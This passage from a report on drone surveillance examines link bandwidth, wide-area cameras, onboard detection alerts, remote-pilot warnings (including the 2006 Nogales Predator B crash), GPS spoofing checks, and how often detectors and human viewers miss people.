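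The proposed remedy is to keep the low-quality video running for context and add sharp stills of selected regions. In one version, the drone sends a still when software detects something in the compressed video but can't classify it with confidence. This should help an operator identify an object that the software has detected. But a detector on the drone proposes the regions, so any object it misses stays blurred.

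Delay matters most when the target is moving. Hobbs reports in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that a command takes around a tenth of a second to reach a drone from a nearby ground antenna. Over a satellite link, the pilot may wait a second or more to see the result of a command. A car at 60 km/h travels 17 meters in a second, so it is awkward but not impossible to follow in a picture 105 meters wide.

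Longer delays can stop an operator from correcting a bad picture. DOT&E found that images from the Global Hawk's new camera took so long to arrive over its older data link that the operator couldn't tell when to retake one. By the time someone sees that a cloud blocked the view, the aircraft may be far past the spot.

When the link is lost, the operator's picture stops while the drone continues on its stored plan. Hobbs notes that an outage can last from milliseconds to hours. The camera may record throughout, but the operator gets no evidence from it until the link returns or the drone lands.

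Link capacity is a firmer limit than any of these delays. Shephard Media's *Squeezing broadband data down a narrowband pipe* describes a system from the American firm ITT for sending the output of a wide-area camera, 4,800 megabits per second, through a link that carries 45. That requires a reduction of more than a hundred to one, while standard video compression manages thirty to one at best, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Video to Knowledge* (2011). The usual way to make up the difference is to send some parts of the scene in full and leave others out.

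### Wide-area cameras and who chooses the windows

A wide-area system uses an array of cameras to cover a whole town, instead of the narrow "soda straw" view. The best-known one is Gorgon Stare, which the US Air Force began flying on Reapers in March 2011. According to FlightGlobal, it covered 16 square kilometers at first and up to 100 from 2014, when it received the ARGUS-IS sensor, developed by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the defense company BAE Systems.

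*Proposed drone spy system fails testing, according to draft report* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) quotes Air Force testers' verdict that the first version of Gorgon Stare was "not operationally effective." Before it went into service, an Air Force general had promised that "we can see everything." *Gorgon Stare Blinks A Lot; Testers Say Don't Field Til Fixed* (2011) reproduces a summary of the findings by Winslow Wheeler, a defense budget analyst who had obtained the test memo. Live daylight pictures were good enough to track vehicles but not people. They came at two frames per second and reached troops in the field 2 seconds late. One kind of ground station received them 12 to 18 seconds late. At 60 km/h, a car moves 8 meters between frames and 200 to 300 meters before that ground station shows it. A black triangle moved through some of the imagery where pictures from neighboring cameras failed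 to meet, and frames sometimes dropped out for several minutes.

David Deptula, a retired general who had run Air Force surveillance, told FlightGlobal that the testing process and human errors had caused these problems. Later versions have better sensors and links, so the old figures don't describe the current system. They still show that "covering" a town can mean several things.

ARGUS-IS shows most clearly how much more a drone can record than it can send. It combines 368 cameras of about five megapixels each into a picture of 1.8 billion pixels, 12 times a second. New Atlas puts the raw data at 32.4 gigabytes per second and the capacity of the link at 34.25 megabytes per second, a ratio of almost 950 to 1, so sending one minute of raw data would take nearly 16 hours.

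*A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas* describes how the developers of ARGUS-IS planned to work within this limit. The drone sends at least 65 video windows of 640 by 480 pixels each, which together contain about 20 million pixels, or 1.1 percent of the full picture. At the paper's example resolution of 15 centimeters per pixel, each window covers 96 by 72 meters, about the same area as the soda straw. Users therefore have at least 65 soda straws that they can point in different directions at the same time. The developers of an infrared version aimed for at least 130 streams, according to DARPA's *ARGUS-I* page.

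People on the ground choose the windows. They mark places on a map, and can pick a building or road junction for the system to watch or a vehicle or person for it to follow, according to the U.S. Army's *Warfighters to get improved 'eyes in the sky'*. They can also lower a window's resolution to make it cover more ground. Software also sends them small images of every vehicle-sized moving object it detects across the whole field of view. Users should therefore still receive a small image of a truck driving outside the windows, but they won't see a parked truck or someone on foot there unless they happen to open a window on that spot.

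Selecting imagery by movement can also leave parts of the picture out of date. Sonoma, an earlier wide-area system from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, sent the areas around moving objects twice a second but refreshed the background only once a minute. The ground station merged the two into one display, according to the laboratory's *Surveillance on the Fly* (2006). An operator would see cars moving normally down a street, while the image of its parked cars, doorways and bystanders might be almost a minute old.

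The current Gorgon Stare records up to 8.1 billion pixels by day but only 180 million in infrared, according to Sierra Nevada Corporation's *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features*. If the night image covers the same area, each part of the ground gets one forty-fifth as many pixels. The maker also advertises a function that automatically opens a live window when another intelligence source reports a location. The operator gives up some control over where to look, but the choice draws on evidence from outside the camera, so it protects better against misses that go unnoticed than letting the camera's own detector choose.

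### Alerts and image crops in place of video

A drone can also search its own images and send only what it finds. *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* (2025) describes an extreme version for checking solar panels. The drone sends a short text record of each defect, with a link to images that a person can check, and no continuous video. This cuts the traffic from megabytes per second to kilobytes per alert. The method suits solar panels because they stay in place and can be inspected again later.

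ViDAR, a camera system for searching the sea, applies the same idea to surveillance. Its cameras scan a 180-degree arc, and its software searches the images for anything on the surface. According to its developer, Sentient Vision, the drone sends a still image of each detection and nothing else from the search. The operator watches a row of these stills and can click on one to turn the aircraft's zoom camera toward the object. In a US Coast Guard trial in 2016, ViDAR detected a 40-foot boat at 17.7 nautical miles, a life raft at 3.7 and a mannequin in the water at 1.5. These figures cover only successful detections, so they don't show how often ViDAR failed.

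No operator could do this search by eye. A small drone with ViDAR has covered as much as 1,000 square miles per flight hour, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). That is about 0.7 square kilometers every second, more than a hundred times the area of the view in the soda straw example.

Clicking on a still gives the operator a live picture without the software's labels, but the software determines where the camera points. The operator can see that a "boat" is actually a floating log, but can't see a raft two miles away that ViDAR failed to detect.

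Seapower's *Shield AI Delivers First ViDAR Payloads to NAVAIR* (2025) reports that Shield AI, which bought Sentient Vision in 2024, delivered its first ViDAR units for US Marine Corps drones in March 2025. In a sponsored interview, Breaking Defense's *Passive wide-area ISR sensors can make a huge difference for warfighters* (2025), the company's Mark Palmer described a new pod version with three to five fixed cameras. It combines deep learning with older methods that look for changes and anomalies. Palmer said the older methods need only one or two pixels to detect an object, compared with 10 or 15 for many modern systems. They can therefore alert the operator to a camouflaged tank without recognizing it as one, and the operator then judges what it is from a thumbnail image.

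The pod can also fly without transmitting, so that an enemy cannot locate the drone by its signals. It then stores its data and sends it in a short burst or delivers it after landing. The operator can request nothing until the drone transmits or lands, whereas with a working link and a zoom camera, a closer look takes about as long as turning the camera. Palmer did not specify whether a burst would contain all the footage or only the detections, but a short one could hardly carry everything several cameras had recorded.

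Other recent systems do even more of the work on the aircraft. Teledyne FLIR's Prism A-ISR detects and classifies objects on the ground and follows up to 16 at once, according to InternetUA's October article *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026) ("New AI for drones tracks up to 16 targets without an operator's help"). A drone with this system does not have to send continuous video or wait for an operator's decision. Before the analysis starts, software removes noise and haze from the image and increases its resolution. If the operator sees this processed image, it may be easier to search than the original, but some of its detail is the software's estimate. It is unclear from the announcement whether the drone keeps the video it does not send.

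Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports on a 2026 demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, in which the Swedish company Scaleout tested what happens when such a system loses its connection. The test used two computers on the ground. After the link to one was cut, that computer kept analyzing images at full speed and logging its detections. When it reconnected, it first sent a signal that it was working, then critical alerts, and later technical data. This protects alerts from being lost in an outage. The computer was not set to send video, so the test gives no reason to think an overseer could have checked what the software had not flagged.

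Continuous video remains common, particularly on small drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (U.S. Army, 2025) reports that in August 2025 soldiers still searched the video from the US Army's small drones by eye, while researchers worked on adding target recognition. Some newer aircraft already have it. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) described an exercise in which an army unit flew the Vector AI, a reconnaissance drone with software that detects and tracks objects. The unit would normally have sent soldiers within range of direct fire to find the enemy.

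Automatic selection is most dangerous when the same error affects both the alert and the picture. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) gives an example. Its software divides an aerial image into regions, estimates how many real objects each contains, and sends the regions whose estimates seem to justify the data required. In one image, it dropped a 192-by-144-pixel region over a crowd, although the region contained the centers of 35 tiny objects. The detector had marked only 11 possible objects there, all with scores below 0.04, so the software estimated that the region contained fewer than one real object. Sending the region would have taken 4.9 kilobytes at high quality or 1.8 at low quality.

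If the drone had sent the whole image to the ground, an operator might have noticed the crowd that the software missed. Without that region of the image, the operator is certain to miss the crowd too.

The same work includes a remedy that adds little data, an optional preview of the whole scene at a quarter of the resolution. It takes 0.019 bits per pixel, about a tenth of the 0.2 bits per pixel used to compare methods in that work. The preview would blur most tiny objects, but an operator could still see a street or a square that the software had ignored and ask for a better picture of it. The drone can supply that picture only if it has kept the original or can look again.

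### Footage that exists and footage that someone watches

Video can be sent or stored without anyone seeing it. When Gorgon Stare was about to enter service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Deptula expected each Reaper to deliver 10 video feeds instead of one. Not long afterward, another general, Larry James, said that Gorgon Stare and a second program, Blue Devil, were producing 53 terabytes a day, which the magazine equated to "12 years of video." Watching that much video in a day would take about 4,400 people working around the clock, or 13,000 in eight-hour shifts.

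The best argument for onboard detection is that without an alert, often nobody watches the recording at all, and a detector that finds most threats is much better than that. Shield AI's *Vision Systems* page promotes ViDAR as a way to show operators "prioritized detections instead of raw video." That seems reasonable for a search covering 1,000 square miles an hour. It is harder to justify for one police drone over one street, where the link can carry the video and a person could watch it.

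Keeping the unsent footage is a partial safeguard. Gorgon Stare recorded its entire mission on the aircraft without loss of quality and made the recording available after the flight, according to sUAS News' *U.S. Air Force's Gorgon Stare wide-area persistent surveillance system* (2012). In the earlier tests, however, this better imagery took too long to download for timely analysis. Navy SBIR describes a wide-area system for the US Navy with a processor that can store six or more hours of mission data, and users can review the recording while the live picture continues.

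Such recordings are most useful to someone who already knows where to look. After a bombing, analysts can find the right street in the footage and rewind until they see who left the bomb. But if the software misses a threat and nothing has happened yet, they have no reason to open the recording.

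## Warnings about the aircraft, its navigation and its data link

A failing engine, ice on the wings, another aircraft or false position data can endanger a surveillance drone. Pilots aboard an aircraft often hear or feel trouble before they look at an instrument. A remote pilot relies on a sensor on the drone to measure the problem, the data link to carry the measurement to the ground, and a display or tone in the control station to draw attention to it. If any of these steps fails, the pilot may get no warning, or one that doesn't show what is wrong.

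### What a remote pilot can't hear or feel

*Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008) compared the two kinds of pilot for the FAA, emergency by emergency. Williams also sent drone manufacturers a questionnaire. Two pilots with 12 and 13 years' experience on the Hunter, a US Army reconnaissance drone, described what their control station showed in 2006.

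| Danger | What a pilot aboard an aircraft may notice | What a Hunter pilot got |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Changed noise, vibration, a swing to one side, a different feel in the controls, gauges, an alarm | Engine speed in red, and written warnings |
| Electrical failure | Gauges, sometimes an alarm | A voltage reading and a generator warning |
| Icing | Visible ice, changed engine and wind noise, vibration, stiffer controls, gauges | No ice sensor, only indirect signs in other readings or ice visible through the camera |
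| Stall (loss of lift, usually at low speed) | Soft controls, less wind noise, shaking, a change in motion, airspeed reading, an alarm | Airspeed, altitude and attitude readings, but no specific warning |
| Turbulence | Motion, forces on the controls, the view outside, instruments | Swings in the pitch and roll readings |
| Lost data link | Does not arise | Signal gauges that turn orange, and written warnings |

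For an engine failure, Williams lists six kinds of evidence for a pilot aboard and two for a remote pilot (the engine displays and an audible warning). For icing, Williams lists six for the pilot aboard and one for the remote pilot. Most of the evidence the remote pilot lacks would attract attention by itself. A pilot aboard can feel the engine shaking while studying a map, but a number that turns red helps only someone looking at it. Electrical failure is an exception, because neither pilot can feel it.

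Instrument readings can still give a remote pilot information that the warnings lack, much as raw video can reveal something the detection software missed. A Hunter drone gathering ice loses altitude while its engine speeds up to compensate. A pilot who connects the two readings can suspect ice even without a warning. But the pilot must know what the combination can mean and check the instruments regularly. Ice can also block the tube used to measure airspeed and make that reading false.

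On the Hunter, the engine speed reading changed color only when it crossed a limit, so the color gave the pilot no advance warning. Older dials have colored arcs around the edge, so a pilot can see the needle approaching the limit and how fast it is moving.

Williams reviewed accident reports for four military drones and judged that missing sensory information had contributed to 17 to 19 percent of accidents for three of the drones and 3 percent for the fourth. These figures are rough because many of the reports lacked the detail needed for a firm judgment.

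The inventory describes control stations of almost twenty years ago. Some makers later added displays, including one that showed dangerous stress on the airframe of the Helios, a solar-powered drone that had broken up in turbulence. In an earlier experiment that Williams describes, a vibrating joystick alerted pilots to turbulence better than a shaking camera picture did, with or without a tone. Current control stations for police drones, such as Skydio's, put alerts in each drone's video window. But pilots still depend on displays. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a review from January 2026, treats reliance on indirect sensory information as one of the conditions that set remote pilots apart. It cites an analysis that attributed 13 of 274 drone incidents and accidents in an FAA database to poor awareness of the situation. Williams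 used a different category, so the lower percentage is not evidence of improvement.

Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, asked 23 remote pilots to recall hazards and errors, and collected 90 incidents. Hobbs recounts one in which a drone with a stuck throttle failed to level off. The pilot noticed the climb only when the aircraft was 300 feet above its commanded altitude, explaining, "We don't hear or feel anything." Such recollections are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't establish how often it does.

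### The crash at Nogales

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone (also known as the MQ-9 Reaper) crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what happened.

According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel supply when used by the pilot and the camera's iris when used by the camera operator. For the pilot, the forward position supplied fuel and the middle position cut it off. For the camera operator, the lever normally stayed in the middle, which locked the iris.

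Soon after the pilot took over at 3 a.m., a screen on the first console went blank. It came back with frozen data, so the pilot decided to fly from the second console. The checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to those on the first before switching. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. When the second console took control, its lever was still in the middle, and the engine lost its fuel supply.

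The pilot saw that the aircraft was not holding its altitude but did not know why. On the first console, engine readings normally appeared on the main flight display and turned red when they fell too low. The second console usually left them out because a camera operator does not need them. A lower screen showed engine warnings, but it mixed them with other warnings and did not rank them by urgency.

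An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault. An avionics technician in the room heard it and assumed that the aircraft had lost its backup satellite link. The link probably was gone by then, since the aircraft switched off its satellite equipment to save battery power after the engine stopped. If so, the technician had identified a real fault, but it was only a consequence of the dangerous one, the stopped engine.

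The forward camera showed the nose dipping when the engine stopped. Williams writes that the pilot took the dip as a sign of a lost data link, perhaps because an experienced pilot of crewed aircraft would expect to hear and feel an engine failure.

The pilot then concluded that the second console had frozen too. On the technician's advice, the crew turned off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link plan, the stored instructions for a drone that has lost contact. The plan told it to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route. Without engine power the aircraft could only descend, and it soon sank below the antenna's line of sight, where the crew could no longer contact it.

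An instructor arrived shortly after the crew cut the transmitter, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions. The control positions were evidence that had been in the room all along and did not depend on the data link, the displays or the alarm.

The second console had been working. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concluded that the pilot should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and restart the engine. In a similar incident in 2004, a crew flying a closely related aircraft for the US Coast Guard restarted theirs. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a required instructor as the probable cause. Contributing factors included repeated console failures and poor maintenance and supervision. Better alarms would have given the pilot a chance to recover, but the errors began before any alarm sounded.

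The shared tone at Nogales and the lack of an ice warning on the Hunter are different problems. The Hunter had no ice sensor, so a better alarm could not have warned of ice. At Nogales, the sensors had registered the engine failure and the data had reached the control station, so the crew needed help identifying the fault more than they needed another sensor. If eight equally likely faults share one tone, a pilot who hears it still has three bits of uncertainty about which fault has occurred. Eight distinct warnings would remove that uncertainty, provided that the pilot recognized them.

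The NTSB asked for clear warnings of critical faults, ranked by urgency. Another proposal was to block any transfer between consoles whose levers were in different positions, which would prevent this mistake even if the pilot overlooked every warning.

### When the data link fails

The data link works in two directions, and the effects of a failure depend on which direction is lost. If a Hunter lost the link to the ground, it still obeyed commands, but the pilot could not see the results. The pilot's readings froze at their last values, which could easily look like steady flight. The station therefore displayed a warning and added a second aircraft symbol to the map, moving at the last reported speed and heading. That symbol was an estimate and would have kept moving in a straight line even if the drone had turned.

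If the Hunter could no longer receive commands, it flew to a set point and circled there until the link returned. If it ran out of fuel first, it released a parachute.

Most drones don't start such a plan immediately, because many outages are very short. Hobbs describes three stages. The drone first continues with its last command while a timer runs. If the outage lasts long enough, the lost-link plan begins. Once the link returns, the pilot takes over again and must make sure control inputs made during the outage don't cause a sudden maneuver.

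Setting the timer involves the same compromise as setting an alert threshold. One pilot's drone kept turning for home during brief outages, which wasted fuel, so the pilot set the timer to almost the length of the mission. This stopped the unnecessary turns, but in a lasting outage the drone would have kept following its last command for hours.

A lost-link plan can also become dangerous while all the equipment is working. Another pilot started a flight with a valid plan but didn't update it as the aircraft moved. By the time the next crew took over and spotted the mistake, the plan would have sent the drone through terrain on the way to its next waypoint. Because the link was fine, monitoring its strength would not have revealed the mistake, and someone had to compare the stored route with the map to find it.

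The NTSB found related problems with the border drones' plans. Pilots did not know exactly where an aircraft would fly first after losing contact. One pilot had set an altitude at takeoff and did not change it when the drone reached an area that required a higher one. A contractor had chosen the waypoints using satellite pictures from a website, some of which were one to three years old. Nobody had used another method to check that the waypoints avoided populated areas.

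Losing the link can also cut the pilot off from air traffic control, since many larger drones relay the pilot's radio calls. One crew in Hobbs's account realized only then that they didn't have the controllers' telephone number. At Nogales, the controllers also stopped receiving the aircraft's identity and altitude, because it had switched off its transponder to save power. According to the NTSB, a military air defense center might have supplied the altitude from its own radar if someone had contacted it in time.

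### Nearby aircraft

A drone flying out of its pilot's sight may carry a detect-and-avoid system to warn of traffic. Its sensors locate other aircraft, software estimates how close each will come, and the control station displays them and alerts the pilot to possible conflicts.

The software needs a precise definition of "too close", which the rules for crewed aircraft leave to the pilot's judgment. Hobbs reports that an advisory committee set one in 2016 for flight away from airports. Drones should stay at least 4,000 feet from other aircraft horizontally or 450 feet vertically. The definition also includes a time limit of roughly 35 seconds before the closest approach.

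Some displays show only the traffic, while others also suggest a range of safe maneuvers. In simulations, pilots who saw suggestions reacted sooner, made smaller maneuvers and came too close to other aircraft less often. Pilots given a single instruction responded fastest. However, a pilot following one instruction has less reason to examine the traffic, and may have little basis for noticing if it is wrong.

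Traffic is one area where a remote pilot may know more than a pilot in a cockpit. Hobbs expected that a well-designed display would almost certainly give better awareness of traffic than looking out of a window. But this depends on the sensors. The receivers on low-flying American police drones, for example, miss aircraft that broadcast nothing.

One remote pilot saw an aircraft on a converging course on the traffic display and asked air traffic control about it, but the controllers had no information. The crew pointed the drone's camera at the reported position, found the aircraft and maneuvered away from it. The other aircraft's pilot was on a different radio frequency and had not noticed the drone. If the crew had only had the controllers' answer, they might have dismissed a correct warning.

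### False position data

A satellite navigation receiver can report a precise but wrong position, for instance when someone transmits false signals. The control station then shows the drone in the wrong place on the map, and it may give no warning because the engine, the link and the receiver all appear to be working. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that false signals have disrupted the missions of US border drones near Mexico.

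Software can check the navigation receiver against the drone's other sensors, but Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, explain that gradual errors can escape these checks. They studied whether a person could help by comparing the live video with the map. The camera shows what the drone is flying over, while the map shows the position the receiver reports. Although both come from the same aircraft, a false navigation signal doesn't alter the picture. The video is therefore independent evidence about position, though it isn't independent of software that searches the same video for threats.

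In a simulator experiment, 36 people each supervised three drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. They counted road intersections in the drones' video, steered around hazards and responded to notices that a drone might have been hijacked. Each person received 15 such notices over the two sessions, eight real and seven false. They judged each notice by comparing the drone's video with its position on the map.

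After only a tutorial and a practice session, participants correctly identified 78 percent of the real hijackings and 84 percent of the false alarms. Before they looked, the chance that a notice was real was 53 percent. At these average rates, a verdict of "hijacked" raised that chance to about 85 percent, and a verdict of "not hijacked" lowered it to about 23 percent. The comparison thus removed about 0.3 bits of the initial uncertainty, which was almost one bit. That is a useful amount of independent information, but a drone that an operator had cleared could still easily have been hijacked.

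The choice of landmark made some difference. Elfar and colleagues analyzed 641 location checks:

| What the participant compared | Share of checks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes in terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Distinctive buildings and other landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Participants chose what to compare, so road patterns may have done well partly because people used them where the roads were distinctive. Open water or unbroken forest would offer few landmarks. Supervising six drones instead of three had no significant effect on detecting hijackings. People who took longer over their checks were right less often, perhaps because they spent more time on the difficult cases. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) identified two main checking strategies and found no significant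 difference in accuracy between them.

The experiment measured how well people judge a position once something has prompted them to look. A notice followed each real hijacking within 10 to 20 seconds, so participants never had to discover one that the software had missed. The hijacked drones also changed course by at least 30 degrees, which is much easier to see than a slow drift.

Elfar and colleagues proposed planning software that removes the need for a notice. It routes the drone over places where people are likely to judge its position correctly and advises the operator when to check. Scheduled checks can catch a false position that has triggered no alarm, but they would also produce many mistaken verdicts. If the drone's position were false in one check out of 100, and operators were as accurate as in the experiment, only about 5 percent of their "hijacked" verdicts would be right.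 Operators would therefore be sensible to check again at another landmark before abandoning a mission.

### Explanations for intrusion alerts

Software can also look for attacks on a drone by analyzing its network traffic and flight data together. Few people can read such data directly, so the alerts are hard to judge, but an explanation might help. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (August 2026).

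The researchers divided 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning into three equal groups. Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts, of which the detector had classified 14 correctly and six incorrectly. One group saw only the detector's verdict. Another had a dashboard that showed which measurements had influenced the verdict and how changing them would alter it. The third could ask a chatbot questions about the same information. Participants answered once before using the tool and again afterward.

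| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. However, someone who accepted every verdict would have judged 14 of the 20 alerts correctly, or 70 percent. The dashboard group beat that by four percentage points and the chatbot group by one. Most of the improvement over the first group could therefore have come from agreeing with the detector more often.

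The last row of the table is more worrying for oversight. It covers cases in which the participant was right and the software was wrong, and people with a chatbot nearly always gave up their correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent explanations made the verdicts easier to accept without checking the data. Participants worked after the event and had no drone to fly, so the results may not carry over to a pilot under time pressure. The explanations only showed them the detector's own evidence in more detail, and they had no camera picture, radar track or telephone call with which to test a verdict.

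## Threats that detection software does not report

Detection software can miss a threat at any of several steps between the camera and the alert. Whether someone watching the same video would notice the threat depends partly on why the software missed it.

### How software turns video into alerts

Most detectors search one frame at a time, and because large frames take a lot of computing, the software first shrinks each one or cuts it into tiles. Venkat and Anjali (2026) compared the two methods in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*. They filmed a person walking along a trail from 117.5 meters up and ran a small standard detector, YOLO11n, on the footage. When they shrank each frame from 3,840 pixels wide to 640, the walker was among the detector's 16 strongest candidates in 1.8 percent of frames, compared with 91.7 percent when they cut each frame into 24 full-resolution tiles.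 Shrinking a frame sixfold in each direction turns 36 pixels into one, which leaves very little of a distant person. Tiling avoids this but takes 24 times as much computing.

The detector then looks for candidate objects and scores them. *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built for mountain rescue in Croatia. It converts a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph into a grid of 125 by 93 cells and scores each cell for the presence of a person. Neighboring cells with high scores become one candidate. A detector trained on several categories, such as person, car and truck, scores each candidate for each category. It has no score for anything outside its training, so an unfamiliar threat gets a wrong label or only weak scores.

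The next step removes duplicates. Tiles usually overlap so that a person cut off at the edge of one appears whole in another, but the same person may then get two boxes. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) removes the extra boxes with a common method called non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that largely cover the same spot. The method can also delete the box of a second person standing very close to the first. This error matters much more to a crew checking whether a suspect is alone than to one looking for a lost hiker.

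The operator sees only candidates that score above the alert threshold, and this cutoff can exclude more people than the search for candidates misses. On mountain search images, Venkat and Anjali's detector produced at least a weak candidate for 81 percent of the people. Only about 45 percent had a candidate above the threshold, which the researchers had set to allow one false alarm for every two images. The threshold therefore excluded roughly 36 percent of the people, and the detector produced no candidate for another 19 percent.

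With video, the software also links detections from successive frames into tracks, so that one person doesn't set off a new alert in every frame. Bennitt, Costelloe and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge*, used tracking to count a herd of Cape buffalo in drone footage from Botswana. Some tracks broke off when the detector lost an animal and started again later, and others jumped from one animal to its neighbor. Of 4,868 tracks, the researchers kept the 2,972 that fully crossed a counting line. People who reviewed the video found about 700 more buffalo that had crossed without a track, or 19 percent of the 3,676 animals counted.

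If tracking software mistakenly switches from one person to another, it can leave the label "suspect" on a bystander while the real suspect walks away unmarked. A system may also raise an alert only after a detection has lasted for several frames. This prevents many false alarms, but someone who is visible only while crossing a gap between two trees may never trigger an alert.

### How often detectors miss people

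Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors of different designs on wilderness photographs taken from high altitude and on frames from lower-altitude video of actors playing lost or injured people. They added simulated smoke, dust, darkness and other conditions to the same images. They set each detector's alert threshold on clear images and then kept it fixed, as a crew would during a flight.

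| Images | People found |
|---|---|
| Clear, lower altitude | 88–89% |
| Clear, high altitude | 75–79% |
| Heavy simulated smoke | 15–41% |
| Heavy simulated dust | 5–16% |
| Simulated low light, similar to dim dusk | 0% |
| Real night images from cities | 0.3% (2 of 759 people) |

The last row covers only one of the detectors, and darkness may not fully explain its failure. It was trained on staged rescue scenes, which look very different from artificially lit city streets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run the daytime comparison that would separate the effect of darkness from that of unfamiliar scenes.

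These rates determine how much an operator can conclude when the software gives no alert. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone is in the picture, and ignore false alarms. If the detector finds 89 percent of people, the lack of an alert lowers that chance to 1.2 percent. In heavy smoke, where the same detector found 39 percent at lower altitude, the chance falls only to 6.3 percent. In the simulated dusk it stays at 10 percent, because the detector would have reported nothing whether or not someone was there. Operators therefore need to know how the software performs in the conditions they are flying in.

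Venkat and Anjali got lower detection rates even without bad weather. YOLO11n found 54.5 percent of people in thermal images and 45 to 53 percent in mountain images, depending on how many false alarms they allowed. The mountain images came from the same wilderness collection that Vinaykumar and Kamasani used. However, Venkat and Anjali tested the detector only at locations not in its training data, and they used smaller versions of the images. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

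Testing at new locations is closer to real use, since a search drone usually flies over ground that was not in its detector's training images. Published test sets can be much easier. Venkat and Anjali downloaded a copy of the mountain collection in which 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images, and they removed the duplicates before running their tests.

In the same study, alert thresholds that met a false-alarm target at one location produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms at others. A crew that gets three times the expected false alarms has a good reason to raise the threshold, which would make the software miss more threats.

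Detection went worse in a real search than in any of these tests. Venkat and Anjali recount that Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84 percent of people in the mountain collection, but in the search footage it produced no useful lead, labeled bushes and rocks as people, and missed members of the search team.

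All these rates are for people. Detectors probably miss fewer cars, because a car covers many more pixels than a person when seen from the same height, but the rates for people don't show how many fewer.

Detection rates also depend on human labels, because testers usually count as present whatever labelers have marked. Labelers disagree. In *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery*, volunteers and experts agreed with each other on 81 percent of the waterbird locations they marked in drone images. If the labelers and the detector both overlook someone, nobody records a miss. True detection rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than published ones, except where the testers placed the targets.

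### People and software searching the same images

Gotovac and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They photographed four simulated mountain rescues from a drone and asked 48 participants to find the missing people. Each participant searched two of the image sets unaided and two with the software's marks drawn on the pictures.

The software found about 90 percent of the missing people, and unaided participants found 66 percent. With the software's marks on the pictures, participants found 72 percent. They could have found more people than the software by accepting its correct marks and adding a few people it had missed, but they overlooked or rejected many people it had marked. About half of them missed one person at the very edge of a picture, even though the software had marked that person.

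Individual images give a better idea of what each could add to the other:

| Person in the image | Software | Participants without marks | Participants with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two people in a rocky scene | Missed | 44% found the person | 19% found the person |
| A person in an open field | Found | 12% found the person | Low, but no exact figure |

The person in the rocky scene was harder than average for people to find too. Unaided participants found this person 44 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent overall. A viewer who searched the whole picture therefore still had a fair chance of correcting the software's miss. Participants whose copy had a mark on the other person in the scene did much worse, though the exact difference is uncertain because only about two dozen people searched each version.

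In the open field, the software easily found someone whom nearly nine out of ten unaided viewers missed. Gotovac and colleagues think the viewers had difficulty because black or white clothing was hard to tell from shadows and stones. The software and the viewers missed some of the same people, but each also found at least one person the other missed.

The unaided result seems fairly typical. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) cites an earlier measurement in which the average person found 68 percent of the people in such images, at 33 seconds per image. Those figures are for fewer than about 200 images, and performance fell as people grew tired. A Croatian search can produce more than 2,000 images a day, which would take over 18 hours to examine at that speed.

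Wildlife counts provide more evidence. The buffalo count is the clearest example of people finding what software missed, but its reviewers had much better conditions than a drone operator. They watched 20-second clips, concentrated on a third of the picture at a time, and knew that their only job was to find unmarked animals. When two of them independently checked eight clips, one found three buffalo that the other had missed. Because the marks were visible throughout, the count does not show how many of the 2,972 tracked buffalo a person would have missed without them.

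People working without software also miss different things from each other. In *Unmanned Aerial Survey of Elephants*, four people searched the same drone images, which contained 34 elephants, and missed 1, 3, 5 and 11 of them. The person who missed 11 worked fastest. In live counts from a crewed aircraft, about 36 percent of one observer's sightings had no match from a second observer on the same side, according to *Errors in aerial survey count data*.

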